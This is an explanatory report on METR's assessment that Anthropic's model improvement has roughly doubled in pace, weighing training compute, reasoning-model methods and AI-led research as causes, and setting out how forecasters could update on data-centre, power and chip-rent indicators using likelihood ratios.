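Models of AI research rely on guesses about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon tests, gave forecasters a detailed outside assessment of progress at one laboratory, Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If METR is right, AI progress can accelerate without a breakthrough in the supply of chips or power.

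### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

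The records covered models that Anthropic had not released and included the date each model became available to most employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment. A model can start helping with research on that date, months before the public sees it. METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

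Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on something it couldn't show, but readers still can't check much of the case for themselves.

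### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from the same kind of scale that Ho and colleagues used. The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, so researchers can compare models that were given different tests. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

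METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches or squeezes parts of the scale. If ten points near the top take less real improvement than ten points lower down, steady progress looks like acceleration. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out a very small speed-up.

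METR offered two interpretations of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with other companies misleading.

The shape of the rise is also in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, and a gain from moving up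 a size does not recur every year.

METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded answers. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

### Why training compute was probably not the cause

METR had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in pre-training and in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward part of post-training. The Associated Press reports that METR could "confidently" rule out training compute as the explanation (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The figures are secret, but a rough calculation from public research supports METR's conclusion.

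In the data from Ho and colleagues, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, and fivefold growth in training compute supplied about 0.27 of that. To reach 1.9 times the old rate through compute alone, a developer would need another 0.5 units a year from it. At 0.168 units for each natural-log unit of compute, the required growth is:

e^((0.27 + 0.5) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 98-fold a year

Anthropic's total compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. Even the lower estimate of 1.4 would require training compute to grow about eighteenfold.

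An important weakness of the calculation is that its slope comes from the pre-training of Llama models, and a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one spent on pre-training. If Anthropic learned to use reinforcement learning better, its progress could have sped up while its total training compute grew at the old rate. People rather than AI might have caused that acceleration.

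### A second explanation: reasoning models arrived late

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, argues for this explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up, so perhaps the same training methods reached Anthropic a year later.

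Figures for the whole industry fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed no sign of acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic may have the same bias towards tasks that developers can easily train on.

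The time horizon has also been growing faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, and nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These results make it more likely that the acceleration is real, but they don't show how much of it comes from better training methods and how much from AI's help with research.

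METR accepts part of nostalgebraist's argument and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, but calls that guess substantially uncertain. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

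METR's main reasons for the 80% are redacted. The public evidence is mostly testimony, and it is mixed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

### How Anthropic measures its own automation

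Anthropic's figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work. The code counts come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and from a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. The test results come from Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic published the share of research led by Claude in September.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–24 | 8 times |
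| Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | over 45 times |
| Claude's success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks, in six months to May 2026 | 26% to 76% |
| Claude's speed-up of training code in a repeated test, May 2025 to April 2026 | about 3 times to 52 times |
| Research and development led by Claude, February to August 2026 | under 1% to 26% |

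The last row is the closest to what forecasters want to know, but it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The code counts are the weakest guide. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and the capability index has no rise comparable to the later jump to 45 times, even allowing for the different baselines.

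Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out in July what eight times as much code might mean for research. Suppose that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and that AI does not help with the other half. In the simplest model, the researcher's output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. Research also needs compute, so Kwa used a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

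With compute held fixed, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, labour is multiplied by only about two, and research is only about 1.5 times as fast.

In informal polls in October, staff gave a much higher figure for themselves, saying on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, although it had slowed them down by about as much.

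Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, finds the high figure plausible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps supplying the same amount, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour.

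This shows that the staff's answers are consistent with a doubling of progress, but it assumes that AI caused the doubling. If better training methods or hiring caused much of it, AI would need to have contributed much less.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The agreement between the estimates is only modest support for the figure, since both rest on Anthropic's data.

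### Google DeepMind's different account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

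Argon also did well on an outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and slightly behind the two leading models. So a laboratory could still get close to the frontier with more compute and no measured acceleration from AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are compatible, because if improvements are getting harder to find, AI can do a large and growing share of the work while progress stays on its old trend. The interview included no figure to compare with October's measurements, so it is weak evidence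 that Google DeepMind has sped up.

Differences in measurement may also explain part of the contrast with Anthropic, because the companies used different indexes and Google DeepMind assessed itself. Still, AI wrote most of the code at both companies and only one reported faster progress, so forecasters can infer little about the pace of research from the amount of code AI writes.

### Whether compute still mattered

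METR's finding is about the growth rate of training compute. The amount of training compute kept rising, and Anthropic's researchers had more compute each year. The case therefore shows that progress can accelerate without a jump in the growth of training compute, but it does not show that progress would have accelerated, or even continued at the old pace, with a fixed stock of chips.

Research compute is a separate problem, because experiments use far more compute than final training runs at OpenAI, and the same may be true at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute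 rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the public can't check whether the company did it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, disagrees about the facts and holds that labour accelerated but the growth of compute did not. On that view, the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labour. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit later.

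Even if Davidson is right, the case can't show how far labour can replace compute. Suppose that AI multiplied research labour by ten, as Cotra estimates, and that labour and compute have equal weight. The formula predicts algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast with a ceiling of about 6, 2.8 times as fast with a ceiling of 32, and 3.2 times as fast with no ceiling. METR's range is much too wide to distinguish between these three results, although the different ceilings imply very different futures.

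Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to rise by an extra factor of about 2.5 every year just to keep research input growing at the same rate. AI might provide that much extra labour for a while.

METR found no obvious compute or data bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding is plausible for so short a period because Anthropic had already arranged to rent large amounts of computing capacity. It is much less reassuring about 2029 or 2030, when a power shortage could be at its worst.

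## Which observations would tell a forecaster that progress is about to speed up

METR had access to Anthropic's internal records, but most forecasters have to work from public news, such as a fusion reactor passing a test, a satellite picture of a new data centre or a rise in chip rents. How much an item should change their forecasts depends on how much more likely it is to appear when progress is about to speed up than when it isn't.

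### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the news. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the news if a speed-up is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. If the news is three times as likely before a speed-up, the odds triple to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%. Even impressive news leaves the forecast unchanged if it is equally likely in both cases, because its ratio is 1.

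A new power source can have a ratio above 1 either because the electricity helps speed up progress or because its invention is a sign that AI is already good at research.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

The rule needs a definition of a speed-up and a starting probability, and METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, supplies both. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions.

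The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much compute as the last one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

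The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and improvements in post-training were the most likely to speed up. If they were right, progress could speed up without unusual growth in chips or power, and forecasters who watched only hardware would miss it.

The participants also gave forecasts that assumed particular test results. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%, a ratio of 1.03. These ratios are rough, because the median answer may come from a different person each time.

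Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50% (a ratio of at least 4) if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

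METR also asked about energy as a possible result of the speed-up, including whether world energy consumption would double within a single year. The world uses energy at an average rate of nearly 20,000 GW, while the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a total capacity of 20.4 GW, about a thousandth as much. A doubling would therefore come long after AI had started to transform the economy, too late to serve as a warning.

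The experts' median probability for each of the four extreme events in the survey, including that doubling, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level generality, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

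The medians are a starting point at best, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle the question either, since the estimate covers one laboratory for about a year and is less than threefold.

### Three kinds of power news

Suppose that a forecaster starts at the experts' 20% and hears one of the following items in 2027. All the probabilities are illustrative.

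| News | Chance if a speed-up is coming | Chance if progress stays steady | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers achieve a major fusion milestone | 52% | 50% | 1.04 | 21% |
| AI does most of the design of a new energy technology, with no earlier sign of such ability | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |
| The same advance, after AI has already proved famous theorems | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
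| Someone finds a site using a gigawatt for no known purpose | 11% | 10% | 1.1 | 22% |
| The site turns out to contain undisclosed AI chips | 2% | 1% | 2 | 33% |

A fusion reactor built by people depends on magnets, materials and decades of plasma physics, which have little to do with how fast AI is improving. The ratio is slightly above 1 because AI tools may have helped a little and AI companies pay for some of the work. The electricity adds almost nothing, since the first commercial plants are due in the 2030s and the forecast ends in 2028.

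An energy advance designed mainly by AI is much better evidence, but how strong it is depends on what the AI did. *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026) describes how fusion researchers use AI today. Some models approximate simulations that would otherwise take weeks on a supercomputer. Others predict the disruptions that end experiments, or adjust a reactor's magnets in real time. These are mostly specialised models trained on fusion data, so a success with one of them is weak evidence that AI can do AI research. A general-purpose system that chose the reactor concept, planned the experiments and interpreted the results would be much stronger evidence, because AI research requires the same skills.

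Even that evidence would probably arrive late. Griffin and colleagues report that most fusion researchers run their experiments at about ten leading facilities, and that well-checked datasets may cover only a few hundred or a few thousand test runs. After the design work, someone still has to build the plant. By late 2026, AI systems had already solved several famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and nothing has to be built. Forecasters therefore knew that AI could do original research long before any AI-designed power plant could have opened. Knowing this, they should consider AI-designed technology more likely whether or not a speed-up is coming, which lowers the ratio from 4 to 1.5.

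Unexplained power use usually has an ordinary cause. In the table, if progress is steady, nine out of ten such discoveries are something like a metal smelter, a cryptocurrency mine or a conventional data centre. The table also treats undisclosed AI sites as twice as common if a speed-up is coming, because a laboratory whose AI had become good at research would want more compute and might not want competitors to know why. The factor of two may be too high, because companies also hide their plans to keep land prices down or avoid opposition from neighbours.

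A hidden site with a gigawatt of IT power could run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That would add 69% to the compute of a laboratory as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, enough for about two months of frontier progress by the slope Ho and colleagues measured. Forecasters couldn't use sales figures to rule out such a site, because its chips would equal only about 5% of Nvidia's output for 2026. A hidden 10 GW site would need half of that output, which would be very hard to conceal. In either case the chips would probably already be in the sales figures, so discovering the site would change estimates of who had the world's compute more than estimates of how much there was.

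### How Epoch AI measures a data centre from above

Whether a site counts as hidden depends on how much outsiders can normally see, and it is not unusual for an AI data centre to be missing from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The 99 sites in it have 15.7 GW of IT power. If the missing sites do as much computing per watt, they have about 18 GW between them, with a range of 4 to 37 GW across that interval.

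Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data centre to measure, because it has to release heat outdoors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that large chillers are hard to hide. As at Horinger, researchers count the cooling units in satellite images. They also identify the type of equipment and measure its fans, and a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products estimates how much heat each unit can remove:

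IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's conversion, every three gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat:

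144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but most estimates are less accurate. The same equipment can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could check the model against another figure, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The researchers had tuned the model partly on those cases, so it may be less accurate on new sites. They believe 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

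Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. The model once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, where some of the computers are in tents, the researchers also used land-use maps and gas-turbine permits, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

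Estimates of compute are less certain than estimates of power, because Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, as it did for Horinger.

Images also can't show who is using the chips, or for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. A site running AI systems that do research would look much like one serving chatbot customers.

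Satellite images give early warning of new capacity. The sites that Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025 took, or were expected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. Epoch's forecasts for individual sites have tended to be too early. It expected five sites to pass 1 GW between January and July 2026. Its later figures imply that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 did so one to four months late. Meta's Prometheus now has 676 MW of IT power and Microsoft's site near Atlanta has 636 MW, so if total power is 1.4 times IT power, neither has reached 1 GW. Some of these apparent delays may come from revised estimates rather than slow construction.

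Growth in the database's total can be a false alarm, because the total also rises when existing sites are added. In November 2025 it covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, so comparing that total with today's would overstate how much has been built since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite but sells the results to companies, so investors may hear of a change before the public does.

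### What compute rents showed in 2026

Chip rents react faster than construction. Todd argues for watching them in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because the price of compute should approach the value of the work AI can do with it. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an H100 could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote worker, rents might rise from roughly $2 an hour at the time toward a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour.

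The available prices measure different things:

| Date | What the price covers | Dollars per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 |
| Early March 2026 | B200, short-term rental | 2.31 |
| Late April 2026 | B200, short-term rental | 4.95 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, actual transactions | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, advertised price | 3.53 |

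The one-year prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which reports a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The 38% rise in five months was especially surprising because the price of compute had been falling by about 30% a year. On that trend, an H100 would have rented for $1.47 in March, so the actual price was 60% higher. The rise still covered only about a tenth of the distance from $1.70 to $50 on a logarithmic scale.

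SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in rents to demand for coding agents and for AI-generated images and video. Demand must have grown quickly, since rents rose even though chipmakers were selling about 2.5 times as much computing power as a year earlier. But people can want more compute for ordinary work without AI research getting faster, and several other causes also pushed rents up.

The memory shortage increased demand for existing chips. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, so some operators delayed or cancelled new installations. Customers who already had chips refused to give them up, and rental companies hurried to buy more before prices rose again. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, also kept older chips useful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that the cheapest could complete a task for about a fifth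 of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. All of this can happen without faster progress at the frontier.

The type of price also matters. October's advertised price was 50% above the March contract price, while October's transaction price was only 17% above it. Both October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices also tend to lag, because rental companies leave them unchanged until their chips are nearly all rented or too many are idle. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, found that short-term prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, but that estimate is based on less than a year of data.

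*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that five-year contracts brought in $10 million to $19 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $40 million for commitments of three to six months. Owners accept less partly because a long contract makes it easier to borrow, but the gap also suggests that they expect today's scarcity to pass. If they thought AI was about to make every chip far more valuable, they would have little reason to lock in a low price for five years.

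By late November the signs conflicted. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggested that some start-ups had rented more than they needed. Parekh reported that SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30%, that Anthropic was returning chips, and that new restrictions on Chinese companies were freeing capacity. Musk replied that prices were falling for groups of up to about 5,000 chips but rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in these prices because SpaceX rents out chips, but both accounts can be true, and large clusters matter more for training frontier models.

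Growth in customers' spending also slowed. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price of a token fell 39% that month, so spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% in October. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, blamed cheaper models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and cited an economist who found that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. Falling token prices could be a sign of rapid progress in efficiency, but a price war would also lower them.

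A buildup of unsold servers is also an ambiguous signal. If the rental price of chips is rising, the likely problem is a shortage of buildings with power, and a new power supply would help. If the rental price is falling, there are probably more chips than customers want, and a new power supply would make it fall further.

### Comparing the indicators

The table compares seven indicators. The growth rates for steady progress are those of 2024 to 2026, and they were already high.

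| Indicator | What it measures | Lead or lag | If a speed-up is coming | If progress stays steady | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Buildings, cooling and power at each site | Lead new capacity by one to three years or more | Owners enlarge or hurry projects already under way | The largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year | Wider coverage, paused projects |
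| Turbine orders | Plans for on-site power | Lead electricity by months for rented units and by three or four years for many new ones | Orders rise along with chip purchases | Orders rise because the grid is slow | Duplicate orders, refused permits |
| HBM and packaging output | The largest number of AI chips that factories can finish | Packaging leads chip shipments by about two months; new factories take years | Makers expand well beyond their current plans | Output keeps pace with chip sales | Stockpiling, more memory per chip |
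| Quarterly chip sales | New computing power | Lead running compute by about three months | Growth stays well above 2.5-fold a year | Growth stays near 2.5-fold | New chip generations, buying ahead of export controls |
| Chip rental prices | Scarcity of working compute | React within weeks; advertised prices lag | Rents for large clusters and spending on AI both keep rising | Rents resume their fall | Memory costs, changes in contract length |
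| Laboratories' division of compute | Shares for customers, experiments and final training runs | Could lead new models by months, but outsiders often learn it a year late | Research takes compute from paying customers | Shares change slowly | One large training run, a temporary drop in customers |
| Measured research speed-up | How fast a laboratory's models improve | Can lead public releases by months | Several laboratories speed up without faster growth in compute | Rates of improvement stay level | A larger class of model, training aimed at the tests |

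Hardware indicators give the longest warning, but their likelihood ratios are close to 1 because investors approve projects years ahead and would build a great deal even if they expected steady progress. Hardware is better evidence when it departs from earlier plans. If several companies suddenly paid to finish their sites six months sooner, they might have learned something new about what AI could do, though they might also just need more capacity for customers.

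Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose that turbine orders, new construction and chip sales each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and a 20% forecast would rise to 46%. But one company's decision to build a campus can produce all three, in which case the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the forecast should rise only to 27%.

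How laboratories divide their compute would be more informative, because they give up income when they take chips from paying customers. A laboratory that did this for several months, while its AI systems ran a growing share of the experiments, would show how much it valued AI-led research. Companies rarely publish the figures, however. Customers might notice tighter usage limits, but a surge in demand would also cause those.

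Measured research speed is the closest to what a forecaster wants to know, but public data often can't show what caused a speedup. In spring 2026, Todd thought the jump in capability with Claude Mythos was most likely a fluke or the result of unusually large training compute, and estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research only about 1.2 times as fast. METR later saw the company's records and ruled out training compute as the explanation for the longer acceleration. Outsiders without that access would have had good reason to keep Todd's view for months.

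Finding a second laboratory with a measured speed-up would therefore be valuable evidence, and so would a proper search that found none. Suppose, again for illustration, that an outside assessor would find one within a year with a probability of 80% if a threefold acceleration is coming and 30% if it isn't. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or 2.7, and raises a 20% forecast to 40%. Finding none after a proper search has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29, and lowers the forecast to about 7%. If no outside assessor is allowed to look, the forecast should hardly change.
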